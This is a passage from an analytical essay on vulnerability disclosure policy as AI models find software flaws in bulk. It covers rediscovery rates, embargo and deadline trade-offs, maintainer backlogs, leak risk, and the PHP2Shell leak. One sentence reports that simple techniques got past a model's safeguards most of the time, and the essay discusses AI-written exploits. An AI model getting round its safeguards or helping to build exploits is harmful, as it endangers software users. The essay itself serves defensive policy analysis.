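The first row is close to RAND's estimate, and the other two are guesses at how AI might change it. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by early November, other people would find about 77 during a 90-day embargo at the lowest rate, 800 at the middle rate and 4,450 at the highest. Cutting the embargo to 30 days would avoid about 50 of these rediscoveries at the lowest rate and 1,900 at the highest.

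If rediscovery rises in proportion to the amount of searching, the second row requires about 11 times as much searching as the first, and the third about 136 times as much. An elevenfold increase is easy to believe for a program like WordPress, now that a search can cost $25, but an obscure program may still have nobody looking at it.

The constant rate is a poor assumption because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a fifth of flaws are easy, with half of them found again within 30 days, and the rest are found again at 6% a year. Then 10% of all flaws are found again within a month, 19% within three months and 25% within a year. Android's figures were 14%, 20% and 22%, which are closer to this mixture than to a constant rate. Patches also flatten the Android curve, because people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed. If the mixture is roughly right, shortening an embargo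 from 90 days to 30 prevents fewer rediscoveries than it would under a constant rate, because so many happen in the first 30 days.

The risk also depends on who the second finder is. Another friendly researcher will send the maintainer a duplicate report, which does little harm. If one in ten of the other finders is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is about 1.7% at the middle rate and 19% at the highest. Nobody knows the real proportion because attackers don't report the flaws they find.

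Faster rediscovery also weakens Rescorla's case for never disclosing flaws. In his formula, when secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, disclosing a flaw is worthwhile only if the chance that a criminal finds it is above 50%. RAND's 40% over 14 years is below that. If criminals found half of the remaining flaws each year, the chance would reach 97% after five years, which is above even the 91% threshold in the photo program example.

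### Duplicate reports in 2026

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles flaw reports for several open-source projects, asked the public mailing list oss-security whether embargoes still made sense. Reports from people using AI models were flooding his projects, and he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find what a model had found.

Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed and wrote that people should consider such flaws "already publicly known". Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, added that several independent groups using AI models had reported the same flaw to his team during an embargo. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said the Linux kernel project and three makers of DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, seemed to be reaching the same view.

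These maintainers see the reports first, so their experience is some evidence. But they didn't give a rate, and a project that receives more reports will see more duplicates even if the rate stays the same. At the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, a project would see about one flaw with a duplicate if it received ten serious reports a year, and about 25 if it received 200.

ROI AI, a company that joined the discussion, doubted that duplicates were common. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is weak evidence too, because it is consistent with a duplicate rate as high as about 22%. And as Bachmeyer replied, many maintainers have probably stopped answering AI-written reports that they reject.

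Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) mentions "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, which is partly why the company is shortening its disclosure deadlines. The update doesn't give the rate. Anthropic could ask maintainers how many of its reports described a flaw they already knew about, and publish the answer. Even a 5% rate would give it about 250 cases to study.

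Exploitation rates offer some indirect evidence on whether attackers are finding the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* covers VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The rate would probably be higher if attackers with their own models were regularly finding these flaws first. But it covers only published flaws and known attacks, and most of the flaws the labs have found are still unpublished.

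An attacker who rediscovers a flaw may also do more harm than before. In SecurityWeek, Kovacs (2026) reported Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. That makes secrecy more valuable while it lasts, but we can't tell from this finding how long that will be.

The best measurement would come from two labs comparing lists of the flaws their models found. According to Antipov's *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Russian news report, the Chinese company Z.ai used its GLM models to find 2,436 flaws, on average 26.6 years old, in 269 open-source projects. People had overlooked these flaws for decades, so past rates of human rediscovery are a poor guide to how soon another model will find them.

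Suppose two labs searched the same projects. One found 1,000 flaws, the other found 500, and 100 were on both lists. The second lab would have rediscovered 10% of the flaws the first lab found. If both had searched at random, the projects would contain about 5,000 flaws in all (1,000 × 500 ÷ 100). Models probably tend to find the same flaws, so the real total would be higher, but the 10% would still directly measure rediscovery. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

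### Is a flaw that a public model can find already public?

Bachmeyer argues that a model that finds a flaw for a friendly user can also find it for an attacker, and that the maintainer can't know who else has asked. He is right, but an attacker still has to choose the same program, pay for the search and get the same result.

Gutmann (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, noticed that Claude Opus gave him at least some different findings each time he ran the same query. He wasn't sure whether this made things better or worse. An attacker who searches once will probably miss much of what someone else found, but the variation gives less protection against a hundred attackers, because each will find something different.

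Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs over OpenBSD cost about $20 each. If a flaw turns up in one run out of ten, someone who spends $200 on ten runs has a 65% chance of finding it. If it turns up in one run out of a thousand, the same $200 gives a 1% chance, and reaching 63% takes $20,000.

Dahlman (2026) drew a similar distinction on the list between someone running a small model on a home computer and Anthropic spending tens of thousands of dollars. Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux kernel developer, disagreed. He thinks anyone determined enough can run a small model repeatedly until it finds the same flaw, and that bigger models only find it faster.

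Tarreau is probably right about simple mistakes such as a missing length check. He is less convincing about flaws that take a long chain of reasoning to find, because a weak model's chance of success on each run may be so low that no realistic budget is enough. Something like this happened with Firefox exploits, which an earlier Anthropic model almost never wrote successfully but Mythos Preview wrote often.

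A lab can estimate how likely others are to find each flaw by counting how many of its own runs reported it. If half of the runs did, other people with a similar model will find it soon. If only one run in a thousand did, the maintainer probably has more time. Labs could include this number in the report to help maintainers decide what to fix first.

Bachmeyer wants maintainers to refuse embargoes for flaws found by AI and fix those flaws in public. His best argument is that secrecy slows the work, so it can delay the patch. At the start of the discussion, Dahlman had argued the opposite, that dropping embargoes wouldn't lighten anyone's workload and would add interruptions that projects should save for real emergencies.

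Even when others rediscover flaws very quickly, a short embargo usually looks better than none. According to Dahlman, open-source projects that share flaws through the list's private channels can keep them secret for at most 14 days. If half of all flaws are found again within 30 days, there is a 28% chance that someone else finds a given flaw within those 14 days, and that person may be friendly. Fixing the flaw in public shows it to every attacker who is watching, as probably happened with cohttp. A public fix makes more sense when the private process would take months or when attackers are already using the flaw.

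Tarreau has chosen something in between. He leaves unneeded details out of his description of a change, then merges and releases the change quickly. Users get the fix sooner, but a model can often recognise a security fix without the description.

A duplicate report is a good reason to end an embargo early. In the mixture described above, a fifth of flaws are easy to find. If a second report of the same flaw arrives within two weeks, the chance that the flaw is easy to find rises from 20% to about 97%. If nobody else has reported it after 30 days, the chance falls to about 11%. These numbers depend on the invented mixture, but under any similar assumptions, one duplicate should greatly raise a maintainer's estimate that the flaw is easy to find.

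Stanley also worried that AI companies might train on users' conversations, so that a model could learn about a secret flaw from one person and reveal it to another. Dahlman thought this unlikely to matter during a 14-day embargo, since training a new model takes much longer. Bachmeyer was more worried about attackers breaking into the AI services, where they could read about many unpatched flaws at once. A lab can guard against both kinds of leak, but it can't stop someone else from searching the same code.

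### When only an unreleased model can find the flaw

A lab with an unreleased model can find flaws that no public model can, at least for a while. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and about as well on other tests as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It therefore lagged the closed models by four to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

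*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. About five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so, and had considered it too dangerous to release widely. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

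Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It may still miss many previously unknown flaws, so the score doesn't prove that it can find everything Mythos Preview found.

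A lab that is ahead of public models can also have rivals able to find the same flaw. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic was five months ahead of open models but had a close rival in the same month. A government could have an equally capable model in secret. A human attacker may also have found the flaw years ago, since the exploits RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average.

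A lab whose model is the only one that can find a flaw should expect little rediscovery at first, then a sudden rise when a comparable model comes out. If the lab's lead lasts five months, a flaw found in the first week can go through a 90-day embargo before public models catch up, but one found in the fourth month can't. It makes sense to plan for the fix to be installed by the expected end of the lead, which may come when the lab releases its own model.

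The lab should also check whether public models can find the flaw. It should run the best of them on the same program, without hints, about as many times as a serious attacker would. If a model finds the flaw in one run out of 300 on average, 100 trial runs will miss it about 72% of the time, while an attacker who pays for 1,000 runs will find it 96% of the time.

Anthropic used its lead to let selected partners search their software first, and Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws. But finding flaws early helps users only if someone fixes them in time. More than a month after Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, most of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

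## Deadlines that make vendors fix flaws

The sooner someone else is likely to find a flaw, the sooner its maintainer needs to fix it. A lab can't order anyone to do that, but it can set a disclosure deadline and threaten to publish.

Publishing an unfixed flaw endangers the users the lab wants to protect, so the lab would rather not carry out its threat to publish. But a maintainer who suspects that the lab never will has little reason to hurry. The threat works only if the lab sometimes publishes.

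For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team then set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025 it had published 95 of its 2,131 flaws, or about 4.5%, before users could get a patch. It has made only five exceptions in 12 years, according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Vendors remember this because they deal with the same finders repeatedly. CERT/CC compares disclosure to a game "played over and over, by players who share knowledge between rounds".

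Project Zero also argues that publishing a flaw after a vendor misses the deadline does little harm. Its reports usually cover only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine. Anyone skilled enough to do the rest could use other flaws instead, and a patch usually follows soon after the missed deadline. The point about skill is weaker now that models can do some of the remaining work. The argument also depends on the finder publishing only a handful of unfixed flaws, so a lab that has reported thousands can't rely on it.

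### What the vendor pays and what users lose

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of disclosure deadlines. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, chooses the deadline *T*. The vendor then chooses *τ*, the day it releases a patch.

In simplified form, *C*(*τ*) is what the patch costs the vendor, which is more if the vendor has to hurry. *L*(*τ*, *T*) is what attacks cost the users. It grows with every day before the patch, and grows faster once the flaw is public. The vendor bears only a fraction *λ* of the users' losses, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. It therefore minimises

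*C*(*τ*) + *λ* × *L*(*τ*, *T*),

while society would be best off minimising

*C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*).

Suppose a company sells the photo program and bears a tenth of its users' losses (all the numbers are invented). Finishing the patch a day sooner costs $1,000 in overtime. While the flaw is secret, each extra day costs users $2,000 on average, because probably no attacker knows about it. Finishing a day sooner would save the company only $200, so it doesn't pay the overtime, although users would gain twice what the overtime costs. Once the flaw is public, each extra day costs users $50,000. Finishing a day sooner then saves the company $5,000, so it pays the overtime. A company that knows a deadline is coming will pay for some of that overtime earlier, to finish the patch in time.

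Without a deadline, the vendor works at its own pace. If the flaw is published immediately, users lose $50,000 a day until a patch is ready, even if the vendor works as fast as it can. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to finish a patch, but only if it hurries.

Microsoft has objected to deadlines, arguing that faster is not always better, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. A rushed patch can fail or break something else. But when Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor choose the quality of its patch, more time didn't always lead to a better one. They also found that the best deadline is shorter if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by turning off the caption reader.

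### Ninety days or thirty

The choice between a long and a short deadline comes down to two kinds of dangerous day. On a private day, users are in danger only if an attacker already has the flaw. On a day when the flaw is public and unfixed, any attacker can have it. If *q* is the chance that an attacker has the flaw on a typical private day, the total danger is

*q* × private days + public unfixed days.

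Suppose a company receives 100 reports and works faster under a shorter deadline, but misses it more often. These numbers are invented too.

| | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in time | 95 flaws, on day 60 | 80 flaws, on day 25 |
| Fixed late | 5 flaws, on day 110 | 20 flaws, on day 45 |
| Private days in total | 6,150 | 2,600 |
| Public unfixed days in total | 100 | 300 |
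| Danger if *q* is 1% | 162 | 326 |
| Danger if *q* is 10% | 715 | 560 |

The shorter deadline is better if *q* is above about 5.6%, which depends on how quickly other people find the same flaws. If one in ten of those people is an attacker, *q* averages about 0.6% over a 60-day embargo when half of flaws are found again within a year, and about 7% when half are found again within 30 days. The previous section's guesses about rediscovery therefore give values of *q* both above and below 5.6%.

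The comparison treats a day when the flaw is public as no worse than a day when one attacker secretly has it. The public day is probably worse, because many more people can attack. If it is five times as bad, the shorter deadline is better only when *q* is above 28%.

If the maintainer needs 60 days for every fix, whatever the deadline, a 90-day deadline gives 6,000 private days and no public ones. A 30-day deadline gives 3,000 of each. That is worse for any *q* below 100%, so a short deadline helps only if the maintainer can speed up.

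*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which studies when labs should release models, lists three conditions that the usual 90-day deadline depends on. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers must need a while to turn the patch into an exploit. A shorter deadline is reasonable if the first two no longer hold, but it doesn't help with the third, because users still have to install the patch.

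### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Publishing a flaw does seem to make vendors fix it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching each flaw on any given day before publication, it would take 69 days to fix half of its flaws. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27. Open-source projects released patches sooner than closed-source vendors, and vendors fixed severe flaws sooner than minor ones.

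That study measured what vendors do after a flaw is published, while a deadline is meant to make them act before then. The evidence on the threat of publication is weaker. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 and says vendors then took less time overall. In *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (2011), McQueen, Wright and Wellman found strong evidence that the initiative's earlier deadline of about six months had sped up patching. They also found that it led to more announcements of unpatched flaws, a drawback the economic model predicts. They thought deadlines of 45 and 60 days might not be practical.

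Project Zero has the best record. In February 2015, it began allowing 14 more days for patches that were nearly ready. Since then, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90-day deadline and another 238 in the extra time. Only 60 (3.1%) became public without a patch. Schoen (2022), who worked on the team, reported that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021.

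There was no comparison group, and the team's researchers also moved on to different products. Schoen warned that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on others because they know publication is coming. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported without a deadline. If every finder sets a 30-day deadline, vendors can't meet them all by putting every report first.

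A 90-day deadline was also easier to meet than a 30-day one. Of the eight vendors that received the most reports from 2019 through 2021, only the Linux project took less than 30 days on average to fix a flaw. Microsoft averaged 83 days and Apple 69.

Releasing a fix to users often takes longer than writing it, which limits how much time AI could save by helping vendors write fixes faster. For 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects, Schoen found that developers took about nine days on average to publish a fix in the code, then another 37 to release it to users. A model that wrote every fix instantly would have saved at most nine days, leaving the average above 30. To meet a 30-day deadline, these projects would have needed to test and release updates more often.

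Chrome has become faster at fixing flaws that AI finds. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models' ability to find and fix flaws, reports that in 2026 Chrome fixed flaws in a median of 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, against 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. The AI reports may have described simpler flaws. The review found no general improvement outside Chrome. In the Zero Day Initiative's most recent figures, the median for 28 fixed flaws was 148 days, four weeks past the deadline. This small sample gives no sign that vendors in general are ready for a 30-day deadline.

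### Four policies

CERT/CC has had a deadline the longest. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The table compares its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* with those of Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI |
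|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 45 days | 90 days, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027 and 30 on January 3, 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| More time on request | Negotiable | No | 14 days, if the maintainer is making progress | No fixed limit |
| Attackers are using the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days | 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish |
| The maintainer doesn't answer | Same deadline | Same deadline | Asks an outside coordinator for help after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish |
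| Exceptions for difficult cases | Changes to standards or to the core of an operating system | Rare cases where delay would help prevent very widespread harm | Software that is hard to update, changes to standards, very complex fixes | Case by case |

Unlike the other policies, OpenAI's sets no deadline. The company may publish if a vendor hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", but the vendor can't know when OpenAI will decide it has failed to do so. This lets OpenAI give more time to a volunteer who needs it, but it also puts much less pressure on a company that replies politely without fixing the flaw.

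Anthropic's deadline is close to an older one. A maintainer who asks for the extension gets 44 days for a serious flaw, one day less than CERT/CC has given since 2000. CERT/CC considered 30 days but rejected it, because it thought even 45 could be hard for a large organisation and anything shorter "won't realistically help the problem". It said this before models could find flaws, when an undisclosed flaw was likely to stay secret for longer.

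Project Zero's final deadline will be stricter than Anthropic's because Project Zero has dropped the 14-day extension. Since 2015, vendors have fixed 238 flaws in that extra time. If they had worked at the same pace without the extension, about 15% of all the flaws would have become public before they were fixed, instead of 3%. Vendors would presumably have hurried in some of those cases.

The team is shortening its deadline in stages because vendors said a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They might also put Project Zero's reports ahead of more dangerous ones, or decide that they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will use the next year to become faster at fixing everything. That hope is reasonable for companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which can hire people and change their release schedules.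 But Anthropic gave maintainers, many of them volunteers, about six weeks' notice of its own change.

### Should serious flaws get less time?

Anthropic gives maintainers 15 fewer days for a serious flaw than for other flaws, while Project Zero gives them the same time for every flaw. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it.

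She is right that severity doesn't change the best deadline when we compare only dangerous days. If a flaw does ten times the damage, the days when an attacker secretly knows about it and the days when it is public but unfixed both become ten times as bad. But the company's overtime costs the same however severe the flaw is, so paying $1,000 a day to hurry a fix is worthwhile if it prevents $20,000 of harm, but not if it prevents $200. Attackers also have more reason to look for flaws that give them control of a machine, so severity may affect the chance of discovery.

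The two rules partly reflect what each organisation reports. Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has little need to rank them by severity. Anthropic sends projects many flaws, some of them minor, and a maintainer with 20 reports has to decide which to fix first.

If deadlines depend on severity, someone also has to decide how severe each flaw is. Outside experts agreed with Claude's ratings in 89% of the cases they checked, but maintainers often rated flaws lower. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works at VulnCheck and is critical of Anthropic's program, but the figures come from Anthropic's own records.

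Out of 1,000 such flaws, 915 would get the 30-day deadline under Claude's ratings, and 513 under the maintainers' ratings. Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating. This is probably right, because maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. It also means a maintainer can get 15 more days by calling a flaw moderate, but that delay seems a minor drawback of a policy that avoids thousands of arguments.

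### Maintainers who cannot keep up

The main objection to short deadlines is that volunteers can't meet them. A volunteer who gives the photo program away has no sales to lose. If volunteers bear only 1% of the users' losses, hurrying saves them $500 a day even after publication, which is less than the $1,000 it costs. Many volunteers care about their users more than this suggests, but they still have limited free time.

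By May 2026 several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to slow down. By the company's own count, it had reported 1,596 flaws as of May 22, of which 97 were known to be patched (Openwall, 2026). By November 2 the totals were 5,087 and 629. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three.

Not all of the remaining reports need a fix. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without having one of its outside security firms check them, and warns that some may be false. Maintainers may also decide that a real bug doesn't matter, or fix one without Anthropic noticing. But a gap of seven to one is too large for these reasons to explain fully.

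Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, according to Anthropic, which suggests that most of them are not ignoring the company. A threat to publish is useful against a vendor who doesn't care, but these maintainers mostly seem to lack time.

Anthropic's first answer is to pace the reports it sends to each project. Suppose a maintainer can fix two flaws a month and a lab has found 24. If the lab reports them all at once with a 30-day deadline, the maintainer fixes two and the other 22 become public. With a 90-day deadline, the maintainer fixes six and 18 become public. If the lab sends two a month, the maintainer meets every deadline.

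But the last two flaws then wait 11 months before the maintainer hears of them. The deadline starts with the report, so nothing limits how long a flaw can sit in the lab's queue. Users are just as exposed while it sits there, and nobody is working on a fix. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, and only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers, though some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Labs should publish how long they hold flaws before reporting them, because shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 achieves little if the wait grows by 60 days.

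It also does little for a maintainer if one lab paces its reports while four others send theirs too. These policies don't require labs to agree on a joint limit. An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC could keep one queue for each small project, with the most serious flaws first, and would notice when two labs had found the same flaw.

A better answer is to help maintainers fix more than two flaws a month. When Anthropic has the source code and its tools produce a possible patch, it labels the patch with its origin and includes it with the report. It also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra plan. For a missing length check, a ready patch might save most of the work. For harder flaws, someone still has to check that the patch is complete and breaks nothing. Even expert teams can get patches wrong, and Project Zero has seen several patches that were incomplete or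 added a new flaw.

The number of patches accepted would show whether this help is working. By November, about three fixes a day across 680 projects had not nearly closed the gap. *SoK* likewise found that most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed.

### What happens to overdue reports

Anthropic already has a 90-day deadline, but it has let many reports run past it. VulnCheck noticed in June 2026 that ten findings were overdue and still unpublished, with another 168 due within 30 days. All 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 had passed the 90-day mark by November 2. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch. Anthropic may have withdrawn some of these, and others may be minor, but hundreds are probably overdue.

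On November 16, Anthropic said it was giving maintainers 30 more days to fix the overdue flaws of high or critical severity. It will then publish them on its dashboard, in line with the policy that starts on January 1, 2027. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

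Waiting was probably kinder to users than publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws. But it taught maintainers that Anthropic might not enforce its deadlines. After letting a 90-day deadline slip, the company will find it harder to convince anyone that it will enforce a 30-day one. If it publishes the overdue flaws in January, maintainers will believe the next deadline, but attackers will get a long list of unpatched software.

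Anthropic has also exempted findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers apply for it. This is reasonable, since maintainers shouldn't have to rush to deal with a report that may be false, and fewer would apply if every finding started a countdown. However, Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said what deadline these findings do have.

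The exemption could be large. The 3,225 reports that did not go through the outside firms make up 63% of the total. Anthropic's staff may have reviewed many of them, since the company says a human has generally confirmed every report it sends. If they didn't, the deadline would cover little more than a third of all reports. Anthropic could settle this by marking each entry on its dashboard with its deadline or "none".

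For projects run by volunteers, a lab could name only the faulty feature when the deadline passes, so that users can turn it off while the maintainer works on a fix. This lets the lab publish on the date it promised without giving attackers a finished test case. It isn't safe for simple flaws, though, since a model can often find those from a hint.

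## Who is told before the public

A disclosure deadline sets the day on which everyone may learn of a flaw, but selected organisations usually get the details sooner. This early notice lets a company that hosts a million websites test a patch in advance and install it within minutes of its release. It also lets a security company have filters ready to block attacks. But any organisation that knows about the flaw might leak it, and attackers would then learn of it before users had a patch.

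### The arithmetic of leaks

If each of *n* recipients has the same chance *ℓ* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − (1 − *ℓ*)^*n*.

At 1% each, 20 recipients give an 18% chance of a leak, and 200 give 87%.

Each new recipient adds less risk than the one before. The first raises the chance of a leak by one percentage point, the 21st by about 0.8 and the 201st by only 0.13, because by then someone has probably leaked the secret. Suppose a leak would do $10 million of damage, and early notice saves $1 for every website a recipient protects (both numbers are invented). The first company is then worth telling if it protects more than 100,000 websites. After 200 others have been told, the next is worth telling if it protects more than about 13,400. A lab should therefore tell a few large companies or publish soon. If it tells 200 and then waits, it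 takes on most of the risk of publishing while most users still don't know about the exploit.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. Suppose each recipient has a 0.02% chance of leaking on any given day. If 200 organisations know about an exploit for 60 days, the chance of a leak is 91%. If 20 know for 60 days and the other 180 learn of it only in the last five days, the chance falls to 34%, but those 180 have less time to prepare.

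Nobody knows how often organisations leak the early warnings they receive, but Microsoft's experience suggests that the rate can be well below 1% per notice. Since 2008, Microsoft has sent security companies early details of its monthly patches. It expelled one company in 2012 for leaking demonstration code, and it reportedly investigated possible leaks in 2021 and 2025. If 80 companies had received a notice every month for 15 years, those three confirmed or suspected leaks would be a rate of about 0.02% (3 in 14,400 notices). At that rate, telling 200 organisations would give a 4% chance of at least one leak. Some leaks may have gone unnoticed, though, and if the true rate were ten times as high, the chance would be about 34%.

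### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

The best-known early example of telling many companies about a flaw at once dates from 2008. Dan Kaminsky, an American researcher, had found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It let an attacker send people to a fake site even when they typed the right name. The flaw was in the design, so many companies' products had it, and a patch from one company would have exposed the others' products to attack.

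Sixteen people met at Microsoft on March 31 to plan the repair, and the vendors released their patches together on July 8. The secret had lasted 14 weeks. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it at a conference in August. On July 21 one of them published a guess that was nearly right, and a company that Kaminsky had briefed accidentally posted the full explanation. Exploit code was public two days later.

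So the embargo before the patch worked, while the one after it lasted 13 days.

### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). In August 2026 the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP while taking part in an OpenAI program that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Wiz, a cloud security company, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one. The two flaws together became known as PHP2Shell.

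Both flaws were mistakes in how PHP manages memory, and they could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. According to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's own account, the flaws were in PHP itself, so a website was exposed even if its code was safe. Wiz demonstrated attacks on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular programs for running websites. The attacks needed a long and difficult chain of steps, which AI models helped the researchers adapt to each target within hours.

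| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Calif finds one of the flaws, and about two months of private work begin. |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. |
| October 20 | A forum post reveals the CVE numbers, the affected versions and what an attacker could do. |
| October 21 | PHP releases the patches at about 14:00 UTC. |
| October 23 | A related flaw becomes public without a patch. |
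| November 19 | PHP releases patches for 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. |

During the private work, PHP's maintainers wrote the patches while other companies prepared defences for customers who couldn't update at once. Tzadik and colleagues thank nine of these companies by name, including Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS, Google and Microsoft, and add "many others". Nobody seems to have published the total number of organisations told. Even if only 30 knew, and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would have been 26%.

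Slow repairs also add to that risk. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the work, blamed a shortage of specialists and consensus decision-making for months of slow progress on one flaw, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). A lab that wants a shorter embargo could start by paying for more of these specialists.

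### The leak

On October 20 a user of the Hacker News forum posted the two CVE numbers, which were supposed to stay secret until the patches came out. The user wrote that the flaws affected versions back to PHP 5, allowed a server takeover, and would become public on October 22, and later deleted the post. The source of the information isn't publicly known.

Accounts differ on whether the leak changed the release date. Poireault reports that PHP's own notice gave October 21 as the scheduled date and that the forum post was wrong. But The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum, reports that disclosure was planned for October 22. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), whose guest was the developer who published the fixes, also describes the release as a day early. PHP probably moved the release up a day and then announced the new date as the scheduled one.

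Defenders therefore lost about a day of preparation to the leak. A leak in September could have been much worse, because PHP might have had no finished patch to release. A project can't guarantee that nobody will talk, but it can try to have a working patch before it tells many people.

The post gave attackers a product to search and a good reason to search it, but not the flaw's location in the code. An AI agent found the cohttp flaw from a vague clue, but PHP2Shell was much harder to exploit, and the patches came within about a day of the post.

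### Many attempts, no known successes

Reports of the attacks seem to contradict each other. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release, and *PHP releases emergency fixes as some of the world's biggest websites say* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers were actively exploiting the flaws. But *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wiz, reports seeing only a limited number of attempts by October 27, none of them successful.

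Part of the explanation is that people use "exploitation" for both attempts and successful attacks. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports that PHP2Shell attempts on the company's decoy computers came from nine addresses in the first 48 hours. One address sent 269 requests, so a count of requests can make a few people with automatic tools look like many. The earliest suspicious request came about 16 hours before the patches. The decoys couldn't be taken over, so OffSeq couldn't tell whether any of the attempts would have worked.

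The public tools were also poor. Shriki and colleagues captured two versions of an exploit kit, and neither completed an attack on their decoys. Some other tools used the PHP2Shell name but exploited a different weakness. Attackers could therefore have been active without getting in, so both sets of reports can be right.

Some of Wiz's partners had exploits that worked on a variety of targets but kept them private. A capable attacker might have had one too and used it on a few victims that Wiz wasn't watching. So the evidence shows that no mass break-in had followed by October 27, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

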